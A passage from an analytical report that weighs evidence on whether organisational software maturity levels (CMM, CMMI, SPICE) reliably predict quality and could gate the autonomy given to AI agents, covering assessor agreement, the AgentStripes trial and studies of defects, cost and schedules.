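Even the studies with two assessors did not test whether separate assessments would agree. Simon and colleagues distinguish "interrater" agreement, between people who have received the same information, from "interassessment" agreement, between teams that each gather their own. The SPICE studies measured only interrater agreement. Repeating the interviews would have cost much more, and staff might have learned from the first round what to say in the second. But a gate would need interassessment agreement too, because a company that hires a new appraisal firm gets a team that chooses its own questions, documents and interviewees.

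Teamwork helps with some of this. Assessors normally discuss their differences and agree on a joint rating, going back to the evidence if needed. El Emam and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that joint ratings are more reliable than individual ones, and a benchmark appraisal today needs at least four people. The kappas for single assessors may therefore understate how reliably a team interprets its evidence. But discussion cannot make up for missing evidence from a project that nobody on the team visited.

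That problem could be large, because a few projects usually stand for a whole organisation. In Jung and Goldenson's data, the median assessment covered four projects, and the number ranged from one to 21. Suppose the insurer has 12 software projects, three of which are badly planned, and it satisfies every other area at levels 2 and 3. Two teams each pick four projects at random, and each fails the planning area if it finds a badly planned project. Both teams judge every project they see correctly. The chance that a team misses all three bad projects is

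(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.25

A team puts the insurer at level 1 if it finds one of them and at level 3 if it misses them all. The two teams would give different levels about 38% of the time. If each team examined eight projects, that would fall to about 4%, but the assessment would cost about twice as much. Real teams use more judgement than this when they combine projects, but they can't judge projects they haven't seen. If the insurer chose the projects, it could get level 3 every time.

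The boundary of the organisation is also a matter of choice. ISO/IEC 15504 allows a single project as the assessed unit. The insurer could put its claims and pensions departments in one unit, or assess them separately and get two levels. The areas assessed can vary too. Three-quarters of the organisations in Jung and Goldenson's data had not been assessed on managing subcontractors, a level 2 area. Many of them may have had no subcontractors, but a company that buys its agents from a supplier would want to know whether its rating covered suppliers. Anyone running a gate should therefore require the certificate to list the unit, projects and areas assessed.

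### The same agents, different files

There is much less evidence on the reliability of assessments for AI agents. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed maturity, readiness and governance models for agents, including Microsoft's adoption model, and found none that reported how well assessors agreed on its levels. The review did not cover CMMI AIM or OWASP's grid.

They then measured agreement for their own model, AgentStripes. It grades one released version of an agent, not the organisation that runs it, so the results are not direct evidence about organisational levels. A release earns 0 to 7 "stripes" based on 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise never end, or waiting for a person's approval before an action with real consequences. Like a staged model, AgentStripes has minimum requirements that a high score elsewhere cannot make up for.

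Naik and colleagues tried it on 30 public code repositories. For each repository, software assembled a file of documentation and code. Three AI judges, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, used the file to rate the capabilities, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level. Nobody ran the agents, and without evidence from runs, no release could get more than two stripes.

When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, with a kappa of 0.79. Naik and colleagues also compared panels on 22 repositories. For most of these, the selection of evidence had changed between versions of the software. Only 11 of the 22 levels stayed the same, and kappa was 0.09, about what chance would produce. The panels had changed too, but when new panels judged unchanged files in eight further repeats, every level stayed the same, so the change of evidence is the more likely cause of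 the disagreement.

Where both panels gave a rating, they agreed 84% of the time when the evidence changed and 91% when it was the same, so the judges had not become much worse at rating what they saw. The levels changed because a file showing an essential safeguard might be in one selection and missing from another. The judges typically saw 11 files from a folder of more than 100. For 12 of the 30 releases, they could not decide whether a minimum requirement was met, and each time the material they needed was in the release but not in their selection.

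The rules for missing evidence also affected the levels. Naik and colleagues originally ignored requirements that the judges could not check, which put no releases at zero stripes, 26 at one and four at two. After they changed the rule to give an undecided release the lower of its possible levels, the same ratings put nine at zero, 20 at one and one at two.

Human appraisers should do better, because they can ask for a missing document and the AI judges could not. Naik and colleagues also used no human raters, and they revised their rules after seeing results from the same repositories. Still, the trial is a clear example of how assessors can agree closely when they see the same evidence but give very different levels when that evidence changes. The SPICE studies held the evidence constant, so they could not have detected this effect.

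Naik and colleagues report an undecided level as a range and use its lower end as the headline. A gate for organisations could do the same. If two teams rated the insurer at levels 1 and 3, its agents would keep the autonomy allowed at level 1 until someone found out why the teams disagreed. That would be safer than letting the insurer choose which certificate to show, but a company with one badly planned project in an unlucky sample would wait as long as a company with no controls. Direct tests of controls make such disputes less likely. Two assessors might plant different faults in the claims agent's queue, but they would have little trouble agreeing on how many the engineer rejected.

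## Do organisations with higher levels deliver better software?

Even if every assessor agreed on a company's level, the level would work as a gate only if it had predictive validity, meaning that it forecast results that matter, such as defects, delays or incidents. On average, organisations at higher levels seem to deliver somewhat better software. The difference is clearest between level 1 and the levels just above it, is hard to detect near the top, and depends a lot on which result researchers measure. Much of the evidence is managers' opinions of their own projects.

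### Managers' opinions of their own projects

In an early comparison for the Software Engineering Institute in 1995, Dennis Goldenson and James Herbsleb surveyed people whose organisations had been through a CMM assessment and asked them to rate their organisation's performance in six areas. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) summarises the results. Respondents from organisations at higher levels more often gave ratings of "good" or "excellent" for meeting schedules, product quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and staff morale. Ratings for keeping to budget were not significantly linked to maturity level.

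The survey is fairly weak evidence of better software because it relies on managers' own ratings. Two managers might each finish a project two weeks late with the same number of faults. One, who has just helped her company reach level 3, might call the result "good", while the other, whose level 1 company is always being told to improve, might call it "fair". A survey would then link level 3 to better performance, even though the two projects had the same results. The institute that published the survey had also created the maturity model.

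Bradford Clark's 1997 doctoral thesis compared the person-months that projects took with how fully they met the CMM's goals, after adjusting for software size, staff experience and other factors. Saeed, Usmani and colleagues (2017) report in *The Impact of Capability Maturity Model Integration on Return on Investment* that he studied 161 projects and estimated that each higher level reduced effort by 4% to 11%. A project that takes 100 person-months at one level would therefore take 89 to 96 at the next. The adjustments make this one of the better studies, although the data came from questionnaires. Lower effort also doesn't show that the software was better, because a team can save effort by testing less.

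In El Emam and Birk's study, trained assessors rated the processes, so that managers did not grade both the process and its results. The data came from 70 assessments in 44 organisations or parts of organisations between 1996 and 1998. For each project, El Emam and Birk added up the assessors' ratings of a process across capability levels 1 to 3. They then calculated the correlation between this total and the assessment sponsor's rating of the project's performance, from "poor" to "excellent". A correlation is 1 when two things rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship.

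In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, projects with better-rated design processes did better on nearly every measure. The correlation was 0.68 for meeting schedules, 0.52 for satisfying requirements and 0.48 for keeping to budget. In smaller organisations, design ratings correlated clearly only with meeting schedules (0.45), and their correlation with customer satisfaction was 0.04. Better-rated coding processes there were associated with slightly lower customer satisfaction (−0.23), though that could easily be chance in a sample of 18 projects.

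The testing results are the most discouraging for a maturity gate, because testing is how an organisation finds mistakes before they do harm. In large organisations, a better-rated testing process was associated with higher productivity (0.50), but had almost no association with meeting requirements (0.11) or customer satisfaction (−0.05). In small organisations, the testing rating had no noticeable link with any of the six measures.

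El Emam and Birk suggest that the ratings may not suit small organisations, or that processes may matter less in them. Other research on size is inconsistent. Goldenson and Herbsleb found that size made no difference, while a 1992 study by Lee and Kim linked standard processes to success in small organisations but not in large ones. A gate that treated a 20-person software firm and a bank alike would rely on the level meaning the same thing for both, and there is little evidence that it does.

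Process improvements can also help one result and hurt another. El Emam and Birk describe a study by Gopal and colleagues of 34 projects at two Indian software firms. Training, peer review and defect prevention were associated with less rework but more effort overall. Better technical processes, such as managing requirements, were associated with less effort but longer schedules. Later surveys also had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2004 that not every level brought benefits. A 2007 study by Subramanian, Jiang and Klein, cited by Saeed and colleagues, linked higher levels to better quality and project performance.

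### Cost and schedule on Air Force contracts

In the early 1990s the US Air Force considered requiring every bidder for its software contracts to be at level 3, a rule much like an organisational gate. Flowe and Thordahl (1994), two Air Force captains, noted in *A Correlational Study of the SEI's Capability Maturity Model* that the proposal lacked substantial quantitative support, and set out to test the assumption behind it. They later published the work with Pat Lawlis, one of their thesis advisers.

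They had unusually good data. Air Force contractors had to report costs and progress in a standard format, so companies with poor processes could not drop out of the study by failing to keep records. The main measure was

cost index = budgeted cost of the work done ÷ actual cost of that work

Flowe and Thordahl found that performance improved with maturity level. They measured performance with a cost index and a schedule index, both taken from the 12 months around each assessment. A project that spends $1.25 million on work budgeted at $1 million has a cost index of 0.8. The schedule index compares the work done with the work scheduled by that date.

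El Emam and Goldenson later reanalysed 25 of the projects. They left out those where the assessors had not examined the project itself, and those where the rating came from a buyer's capability evaluation. They also published the figures for every project, which give this picture:

| Level | Projects | Range of the cost index | Median gap between budgeted and actual cost | Median gap between work scheduled and work done |
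|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 76% of actual cost | 45% of scheduled work |
| 2 | 11 | 0.35 to 2.05 | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 11 | 0.79 to 1.13 | 5% | 5% |

Level 3 contractors kept closer to their budgets. If level and cost control were unrelated, a trend at least this strong in the cost gap would appear in only about one in 10,000 samples. For schedules, the figure was about one in ten, and most of the trend came from the three projects at level 1.

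El Emam and Goldenson had first tested whether projects at higher levels cost less than planned, and found no significant trend. They then argued that the CMM's makers had instead predicted that mature organisations would come closer to their targets, so they also counted underspending as a miss. That is a fair reading of the CMM. But three of the five worst misses at level 2 were projects that came in far under budget, which is bad planning but does little harm.

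The three level 1 projects are far too few to represent that level, and no contractor was above level 3. A project could appear twice if its contractor had two assessments, so the sample is less informative than 25 separate projects would be. Even so, these are recorded results from contractors at different levels, and the cost results fit the theory well.

### Defects at levels 1, 3 and 5

A project can finish on budget and still be full of faults, so defect density is a better test of quality. *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) compared defect density across 61 industrial projects, using data from the firm of Capers Jones, a software measurement specialist. It found no statistically significant difference between projects at companies assessed under CMMI and those at other companies.

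Shah (2014), in *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, gives the figures in full:

| Group | Projects | Mean defects per 1,000 lines | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | 29 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 1.44 |
| Assessed, all levels | 32 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 1.86 |
| Level 1 | 9 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0.25 |
| Level 3 | 14 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| Level 5 | 9 | 11.69 | 11.5 | 1.42 |

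Level 3 projects averaged 1.8 fewer defects per 1,000 lines of code than level 1 projects, a significant difference of about 13%. The further difference of about 0.4 between levels 3 and 5 was not significant. The sample included no projects from levels 2 or 4.

Assessed projects had a lower mean number of defects per 1,000 lines than the others but a slightly higher median, which suggests that a minority of them did much better while the rest were no better than usual. Shah used a test that compares projects by rank, so a few very good ones had little effect on the result. The same pattern appears within level 3, where half the projects had at least 13.1 defects per 1,000 lines, the median for companies that had never been assessed. This could be because some level 3 companies had changed how they worked while others had mainly written the documents, but 14 projects are too few to establish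 that.

Level 1 organisations are supposed to be the least predictable, yet the standard deviation across their nine projects was only 0.25, far below that of any other level. Actual defect counts from nine undisciplined teams would normally vary much more, so some of the figures may be estimates. El Emam and Goldenson report that analysts at Jones's earlier firm filled gaps by asking staff to reconstruct effort from memory, and by estimating missing defect counts from similar companies that had recorded them. Shah acknowledges that he had no control over how the companies or Jones's firm had collected the data. He also made no adjustment for project size or staff ability when comparing levels.

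His second comparison used 93 NASA projects that fell into three bands of process maturity. Mean defect density was about 50 in the low band, 43 in the middle and 36 in the high band, which is 27% below the low band. Only the difference between the low and middle bands was significant. Elsewhere in the thesis, Shah found that staff experience with the application, the platform and the programming tools also affected quality, which makes the lack of adjustment for staff more serious.

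An earlier study by Krishnan and Kellner adjusted for both size and staff ability. According to El Emam and Goldenson, it still found that projects that followed more of the CMM's practices delivered fewer defects. All the projects were in one organisation, so the study could not show that defects differ between companies at different levels. But the result makes it less likely that staff ability explains the whole link between process and quality.

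In Krishnan and Kellner's data, the more practices a project had adopted, the less it gained from adding another. Clark's data showed a similar pattern for effort. Both fit Shah's results, in which the significant differences were at the lower end of the maturity scale. El Emam and Goldenson caution against drawing strong conclusions from this pattern, because the number of defects cannot fall below zero. If each level removed 20% of the remaining defects, a company that began with 100 would remove 20 at the first step, 16 at the next and about 13 at the one after, though each step was equally effective in percentage terms. Still, Shah's data offer little support for giving agents more autonomy in organisations at level 5 than in those at level 3.

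### Self-reported and recorded results

All of these studies predate the 2018 version of CMMI. The table includes the study of level 5 projects that the next part describes.

| Study | Sample and measure of maturity | Outcome | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldenson and Herbsleb | People in assessed organisations; CMM level | Self-reported: ratings in six areas | Checked whether organisation size mattered | Better ratings at higher levels in five areas, but not for budgets |
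| Clark | 161 projects; how fully each met the CMM's goals | Self-reported: person-months | Size, staff experience and other factors | 4% to 11% less effort per level |
| El Emam and Birk | 32 to 45 projects for each process; assessors' ratings | Self-reported: sponsor's ratings in six areas | Separate results for large and small organisations | Clear links for design in large organisations, weak ones in small organisations |
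| Flowe and Thordahl, as reanalysed | 25 projects; CMM levels 1 to 3 | Recorded: cost and schedule against plan | None in the reanalysis | Much closer to budget at higher levels, with a weaker trend for schedules |
| Krishnan and Kellner | Projects in one organisation; questionnaire on CMM practices | Recorded: delivered defects | Size and staff ability | Fewer defects with more practices, by shrinking amounts |
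| Shah and colleagues | 61 projects; CMMI levels 1, 3 and 5, or not assessed | Recorded, possibly with estimates: defect density | None | No significant difference between assessed and other projects; 13% lower at level 3 than at level 1 |
| Shah, NASA projects | 93 projects; three bands of process maturity | Recorded: defect density | None | 27% lower in the high band than in the low band |
| Agrawal and Chari | 37 projects, all at CMM level 5 | Recorded by the firms: effort, time and defects | Size and nine other factors | Wide variation in defects, with no lower level for comparison |

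The recorded results point in the same direction as the managers' opinions, and they are better evidence for using maturity levels to decide when to widen AI agents' autonomy. But Krishnan and Kellner's is the only study that counted defects, adjusted for staff ability and compared different degrees of maturity, and it covered only one company.

### Thirty-seven projects at the top level

If a maturity level predicts results, projects at the same level should have fairly similar results after adjusting for size. Agrawal and Chari's *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (2007) allows a partial check, using data on 37 projects, mostly business applications, from four outsourcing firms at CMM level 5. They measured quality by the number of defects customers found in the first three months of use.

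They tested ten possible influences on the number of defects, including the software's size and complexity, pressure to finish early, changes to the requirements and staff ability. Only size had a significant effect, and it explained about 32% of the variation in defects. The other 68% was unexplained, even though every project came from a firm at the highest maturity level.

Their equation for defects is approximately

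expected defects = 4 × (thousands of lines of code)^0.3

For a program of 100,000 lines, this gives about 16 defects. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that only about two in three such projects would have between 8 and 32 defects. So a customer who knew the supplier's level and the program's size could still easily get half or twice as many defects as expected.

Agrawal and Chari report average forecasting errors of about 49% for defects, but only about 12% for effort and time. The 12% looks too low for effort, because the projects varied enormously in size and size left about a third of the variation in effort unexplained. They may have calculated the error on logarithms, as used in their equations. The average effort of about 1,353 person-days has a logarithm of 7.2, and a 12% error in that logarithm would make the forecast wrong by a factor of more than two.

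They conclude that high maturity sharply reduces variation in results. But they had no projects from lower levels, so they compared their forecasting errors with those of older models tested on other companies' projects. They also asked the firms for projects whose size was easy to report, which may have favoured well-organised projects. Requirements changed only seven times on average after the customer had agreed to them, and a level 2 firm might also do well with customers who change so little.

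Staff ability had no significant effect here, which is consistent with Curtis's argument that results depend less on individuals when maturity is high. But supervisors rated their own teams, only 28 projects had complete data, and all four firms may have hired similarly capable people. Testing his argument would require the same measurements at level 1. Curtis does not treat a high level as proof of a good product. TechTarget's *CMMI*, which draws on an interview with him, includes the remark that the model "is not a quality standard".

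### Other reasons for the difference

Money could produce a difference between levels even if the levels did nothing. Suppose that well-funded companies hire better programmers and deliver 4 defects per 1,000 lines, while poorly funded ones deliver 8, whatever their level. Appraisals are expensive, so 80% of level 3 companies are well funded but only 30% of level 1 companies are. The averages are then

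level 3: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8

level 1: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8

Level 3 companies deliver software with 29% fewer defects, a larger difference than Shah found between the same levels. But moving up the levels has not improved any company's software, and a researcher who compared only well-funded companies would find no difference between levels.

This would not matter to a customer who only wants to pick a supplier, because the level would still be a sign of good funding and good staff. It would matter for a gate, because a gate encourages companies to obtain the level. If a poorly funded company spent its money on an appraisal instead of programmers, its level would rise but its software would not improve.

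Missing results are harder to correct for. El Emam and Birk point out that a company whose performance has stagnated or worsened is unlikely to advertise it, and that people with a financial interest in assessments may leave disappointing studies unpublished. If 20 companies adopted the model and it had no effect, defects might still fall at ten and rise at ten by chance. If only the ten that improved published their results, readers would see ten successes and no failures. This problem is worst for reports from individual companies, such as the one by Saeed and colleagues on a level 2 engineering firm in Pakistan, which lists savings but has no comparison group. It can also affect comparisons between companies, because journals are more likely to publish significant findings.

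Poor record-keeping can bias results the other way. A company that does not count its defects cannot take part in a study that needs defect counts, and such companies are mostly at the lower levels. El Emam and Birk cite a survey of 300 measurement programmes begun since 1980, fewer than 75 of which were considered successful in 1990. If the worst level 1 companies are missing from a study, the remaining ones will make level 1 look better than it is, and researchers may underestimate the benefit of moving up.

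Small samples make it easy to overestimate or underestimate an effect. In the large organisations that El Emam and Birk studied, the correlation between the design process and customer satisfaction was 0.47 across 27 projects. With so few projects, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.7. The highest correlation they found, 0.88 between the coding process and keeping to budget, came from only 14 projects. Small samples can also hide an effect, so a non-significant result from 18 projects in small organisations does not prove that process is irrelevant there.

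El Emam and Goldenson reviewed the evidence available in 1999 and concluded that higher capability tends to go with better performance, but that no study had shown that one caused the other. Shah's later work does not show causation either, because he only compared groups of finished projects.

### From an average difference to one company's risk

In Shah's data, level 5 projects had a mean defect density about 0.4 lower than level 3 projects, but individual projects at each level varied by much more than that, so the difference between the averages, though real, is a poor guide to any single project. If defect densities at both levels followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen level 5 project would have a lower defect density than a randomly chosen level 3 project only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the levels did not differ.

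A correlation can also look more useful than it is. The range of likely results that remains after taking the rating into account is

remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − correlation²)

El Emam and Birk found correlations of about 0.5 for several performance measures in large organisations. At that correlation, knowing how assessors rated a project's design process narrows the spread of its likely performance by only 13%. Of two projects, the one with the better rating would perform better about two times in three. The rating is useful information, but it is a weak basis for refusing an agent permission that its own record and the task's risk would justify.

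The usefulness of a forecast also depends on who is making the decision. A regulator responsible for 5,000 companies might reduce total failures by favouring level 3, even if the forecasts for many individual companies were wrong. The insurer that wants its claims agent to work unsupervised does not benefit from that reduction if the forecast for its own company is wrong.

The 25 Air Force projects can show how a gate might work in practice. Suppose the Air Force had wanted projects whose budgeted cost was within 25% of the actual cost, and so had allowed only level 3 contractors to work. All 11 level 3 projects met that standard. The rule would have excluded all seven projects that missed it, but also seven that met it. An Air Force that badly wanted to avoid cost surprises might have accepted that.

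The gate would have helped much less with schedules. Every level 2 project was within 10% of the work scheduled, as was one of the three at level 1. The gate would have excluded those 12 projects to avoid the two outside that range, both at level 1. A level 2 requirement would also have excluded those two. The right threshold therefore depends on which failure the gate is meant to prevent, even for the same contractors in the same year.

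## Does quality improve as one organisation climbs the levels?

Tying AI agents' autonomy to maturity levels would encourage companies to climb them, so it matters whether climbing improves a company's software or whether better companies tend to reach higher levels. Comparing companies cannot settle this. Following one company for years gives better evidence, because many of its managers, customers and hiring policies stay the same while its level changes.

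The company probably also defines its measures the same way over time, whereas definitions may differ between firms. One firm may count a misspelt label as a defect while another counts only crashes, and they may count lines of code differently. For this reason, Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, judged change within one organisation to be the most informative measure they had.

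The drawback is that other things change over time too. Imagine a company where the levels have no effect at all, but better tools cut the share of severe defects by two percentage points every year:

| Year | Maturity level | Share of defects that are severe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 76% |
| 6 | 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 3 | 60% |
| 18 | 5 | 44% |

A researcher who looked only at levels and defects would find that each level lowers the share by exactly eight points. The usual remedy is to find a similar company that went through the same years without climbing:

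effect of climbing = change at the company that climbed − change at the company that did not

If defects per 1,000 lines fell from 10 to 6 at a company that climbed the levels, and from 10 to 7.5 at a similar company that did not, climbing would account for a fall of 1.5 rather than the full 4. None of the long-running studies described here included such a comparison company.

### Twenty years of defects in one system

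The most detailed study is *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter. They followed a division of a large IT company that spent 20 years building an inventory management system for one customer. During that time, the system grew to 7.7 million lines of code and the division rose from CMM level 1 to level 5.

The division rose from level 1 to level 3 over the first 12 years, fell back to level 2 in the thirteenth, returned to level 3 in the fourteenth and reached level 5 in the final years. Teams from outside the division did all the appraisals. If a project ran for six months at level 2 and six months at level 3, Harter and colleagues gave it a level of 2.5.

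The data covered 7,545 defects. Testers at the developer or the customer found 6,190 of these before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the program or made an important function fail, and as minor if it was small or cosmetic. About 58% of the defects found before acceptance were severe, compared with 61% of those found afterwards.

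The records are unusually good because the developer and the customer checked each other's defect reports and followed a written procedure for rating severity. The contract required quick repairs of severe defects but let the developer postpone minor ones, so the developer had a reason to call a defect minor and the customer had a reason to object.

Harter and colleagues then estimated the chance that a discovered defect was severe, adjusting for the project's size, its complexity and how ambiguous its requirements were. At higher maturity levels, the chance was slightly lower before release and much lower afterwards.

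### What -0.069 and -0.370 mean

The published coefficients for the maturity level are -0.069 before release and -0.370 after it. They do not mean that severe defects fall by 6.9% or 37% with each level.

Harter and colleagues used a probit model, which gives each defect a score and converts the score to a probability using the bell curve:

chance that a defect is severe = Φ(score)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score. A coefficient is how much one more maturity level changes the score. For a project average in every respect, the score before release is 0.275, which gives a chance of Φ(0.275), or 60.8%. One more level lowers the score to 0.206 and the chance to 58.2%, a fall of less than three percentage points. For the period after release, one more level lowers the score from 0.348 to -0.022 and the chance from 63.6% to 49.1%, a fall of about 14 points.

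The fall in percentage points also depends on the starting level. For a project with average size, complexity and requirements, the fitted chance after release is 80% at level 1, 68% at level 2, 54% at level 3, 39% at level 4 and 26% at level 5. Harter and colleagues report no period in which the division was rated at level 4, so the 39% figure comes mainly from the shape of the fitted curve.

These percentages are shares of the defects found, so they can fall even when the number of severe defects rises. If users report 10 defects in a level 1 project and 8 are severe, the share is 80%. If they report 40 in a level 5 project and 10 are severe, the share is only 25%, although the number of severe defects has risen from 8 to 10. That probably did not happen here, since earlier research linked higher maturity to fewer defects overall, but the severity figures alone are not enough to rule it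 out.

Hewlett-Packard's experience shows that the number of defects and their severity don't always fall together. Harter and colleagues cite an improvement programme there that, over nine years, cut the density of defects after release to a sixth of its original level, but cut critical and serious defects only to two-fifths. If the amount of code stayed about the same, the share of defects that were critical or serious more than doubled, even though customers were clearly better off.

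### How strong the two results are

The result before release is fragile. The unadjusted correlation between maturity level and severity was -0.009, practically zero, though this may hide some benefit because projects at higher levels tended to be more complex. Adjusting for size, complexity and ambiguity did not make the link significant by the usual standard. It became significant only when Harter and colleagues let the effect of the level vary with those three features, and then only in a one-sided test (p = 0.032). A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that higher levels make things worse, would give a p-value of about 0.064.

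Quality may have improved even if the effect before release was weak. If a company's testers get better at finding severe defects, those defects will make up a larger share of what they find and a smaller share of what reaches users. The figures after release are therefore more informative, and they also describe the failures users experienced. The link was clear in those figures with or without adjustments.

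The number of defects makes the study look larger than it is. Harter and colleagues report an average of 50 severe defects per product before release, which implies only about 70 products. All the defects in a product share its maturity level, and many share a team and a deadline. At least half of the defects found before release came from projects at level 2 or below, perhaps partly because later projects had fewer defects to find.

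### Large, complex and unclear projects

The benefit of a higher level varied greatly between projects. The table gives the fitted chance that a defect is severe in projects that are average except for the feature named. High and low complexity mean half a standard deviation above and below average.

| Project | Before release: level 1 | Before release: level 5 | After release: level 1 | After release: level 5 |
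|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 53% | 80% | 26% |
| Low complexity | 61% | 60% | 77% | 37% |
| High complexity | 66% | 45% | 83% | 17% |
| Small | 58% | 61% | 79% | 33% |
| Large | 69% | 44% | 81% | 20% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% | 78% | 24% |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63% | 59% | 82% | 29% |

Before release, a higher level made almost no difference to simple projects but a large difference to complex ones. Project size showed a similar pattern. Harter and colleagues attribute this to coordination. A small team can often coordinate by talking, but a large project has several teams whose work must fit together, which the CMM's practices for controlling changes and tracking plans address.

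Higher maturity improved quality less before release when the requirements were ambiguous, but ambiguity made no significant difference to the benefit after release. A design review can check whether software matches its specification, but if the specification is vague, a disciplined team may still build the wrong thing. This may matter for AI agents that work from loose instructions.

These results suggest that requiring the same maturity level for every kind of work would be badly targeted. For a small program, the fitted gain in pre-release quality from level 1 to level 5 is zero or slightly negative, so a company that keeps its agents on small, simple tasks might gain little from years of climbing the levels. After release, however, even small and simple projects had a much lower share of severe defects at level 5.

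### Was it the levels or the years?

Harter and colleagues included no variable for the calendar year in their main model or their additional checks. Since the division was at level 1 early on and at level 5 at the end, the coefficient for maturity level could include the effect of anything else that improved over the 20 years.

They tested some other likely explanations. Team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of versions released had no significant link with severity. Managers confirmed that every project used the same programming language and that nobody reused code. These checks make it less likely that a more experienced team explains the result, but they do not address better testing tools, faster computers or the customer's growing knowledge of its own system.

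The division's fall back to level 2 offers the best chance to separate the effect of maturity level from the effect of time. Tools and experience presumably did not get worse in the thirteenth year, so time alone would poorly explain a rise in severe defects while the level was down and a drop when it recovered. Harter and colleagues plot the level and the shares of severe defects month by month, and say that the shares were higher when the level was lower. But they do not estimate the effect of the fall separately or explain what caused it. With about 70 products in 20 years, only a few can date from that year. If a budget cut or the loss of several managers lowered the level, it could also have damaged quality directly.

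Even a model that includes the year as a variable might not separate the effect of the level from the effect of time, because the level and the year rose together for most of the period. The estimate would depend on the few projects around the time the level fell. Data from a sister division that stayed at level 2 for the same 20 years would be much more useful.

### Several papers, probably one division

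Two other studies appear at first to provide independent support. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, examined 30 software products from a major IT firm. Higher maturity went with better quality. It also went with more development effort, but better quality saved even more effort by reducing rework:

net change in effort = extra work on the process − rework avoided through better quality

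The net effect was less effort and a shorter development time, which is evidence against the idea that every additional procedure slows a company down. El Emam and Birk describe the quality measure as the inverse of defect density in system and acceptance testing, so it did not count defects that users found later.

An earlier version, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), reports that a 1% improvement in quality went with 0.61% less effort and 0.45% less development time. If that relationship held for large changes, a company that halved its defect density, and so doubled its quality, would need about 34% less effort and finish about 27% sooner. These figures don't measure how much quality improves with each maturity level.

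Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, followed 31 to 33 products through development, acceptance testing and use. Quality at each stage depended partly on the maturity level and partly on quality at the stage before, so a fault avoided in design did not have to be found in testing. The direct link with maturity was very clear in development. It was weakest in use, where it was statistically significant in one of two calculations and narrowly missed significance in the other.

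The papers may all describe the same site. The 1998 paper describes the systems integration division of an IT company, which wrote 3.5 million lines for a material resource planning system between 1984 and 1996. Harter and Slaughter describe 12 years of products from such a division. The severity study covers 20 years of work on an inventory system, also in such a division. Its first 12 years could easily be the same 12, in which case the system later grew from 3.5 million to 7.7 million lines. The papers do not confirm this, but the sites are very similar, and Harter and Slaughter co-wrote all of the papers.

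If these papers all studied the same site, they are several analyses of one division's history. They can show that a result holds for more than one measure of quality, but not that a second company would get the same result. Any special advantage of that division, such as a stable customer who checked its work, would affect the results in every paper.

The choice of statistical model can also affect the findings. In 1998, Harter and colleagues concluded that maturity improved quality in the customer's tests only indirectly, through better development. Two years later, Harter and Slaughter also found a direct effect. The two analyses probably used many of the same products but different equations.

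The 1998 paper also found that quality improved with each initiative but by less each time, so much of the benefit may have come from the earliest efforts. *Quality Improvement and Infrastructure Activity Costs in Software Development* (Harter and Slaughter, 2003) likewise found diminishing savings from better quality in support work such as computer operations. The severity study cannot test this properly, because its equation assumes that each one-level rise has the same effect on the score. A gate that reserves the highest autonomy for level 5 would therefore reward a company's last improvements, even though its first ones might do more to make its software safer.

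### Comparing projects inside one company

Another way to hold the company constant is to compare projects within it. *Measuring process consistency* (Krishnan and Kellner, 1999) compared 45 projects at a leading software vendor. The CMM's practices were associated with fewer defects, even after adjusting for size and staff ability. Even a fairly modest improvement in how consistently a project met the CMM's goals was associated with a significant reduction in defects in the field.

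This design is less affected by changes over time, at least for projects that overlapped, because they had the same tools and company policies. The study also measured what each project did instead of inferring it from the company's certificate.

Deadlines could still explain part of the difference. A project that drops its code reviews under pressure, as Curtis described, would follow the practices less consistently, and its rushed programmers would probably also introduce more defects. Restoring the reviews without changing the schedule might then help less than the comparison suggests.

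A smaller study by McGarry and colleagues was less encouraging. According to El Emam and Birk, it compared 15 projects in one organisation using an adapted version of the CMM's measures. All the relationships between these measures and performance were in the expected direction, but the evidence was not strong. With only 15 projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

If consistency matters within a company, an assessor should look at the project that will run the agent, because the company's level is the same for all its projects.

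### Thirteen companies with good experiences

Published success stories describe larger gains. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) cites Raytheon, a defence contractor that doubled its productivity and reported savings of $4.48 million in 1990 on an investment of $0.58 million, a return of 7.7 to 1.

Herbsleb and colleagues collected results of this kind for the Software Engineering Institute. They approached 20 organisations that had adopted the CMM early, and 13 took part. The others dropped out for reasons such as confidentiality or a weak connection between their measurements and the CMM. To compare programmes of different lengths, Herbsleb and colleagues converted each result to a yearly rate:

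gain per year = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1/years) − 1

An organisation that tripled its productivity in three years therefore gained 44% a year. The results were:

| Measure | Organisations | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain per year | 4 | 9% to 67% | 35% |
| Reduction in development time per year | 2 | 15% to 23% | 19% |
| Reduction in defect reports after release per year | 5 | 10% to 94% | 39% |
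| Savings per dollar spent | 5 | $4.00 to $8.80 | $5.00 |

The organisation with the 39% annual reduction sustained it for nine years, so its defect reports fell by almost 99% in total. Its last release had no reported defects in new or modified code.

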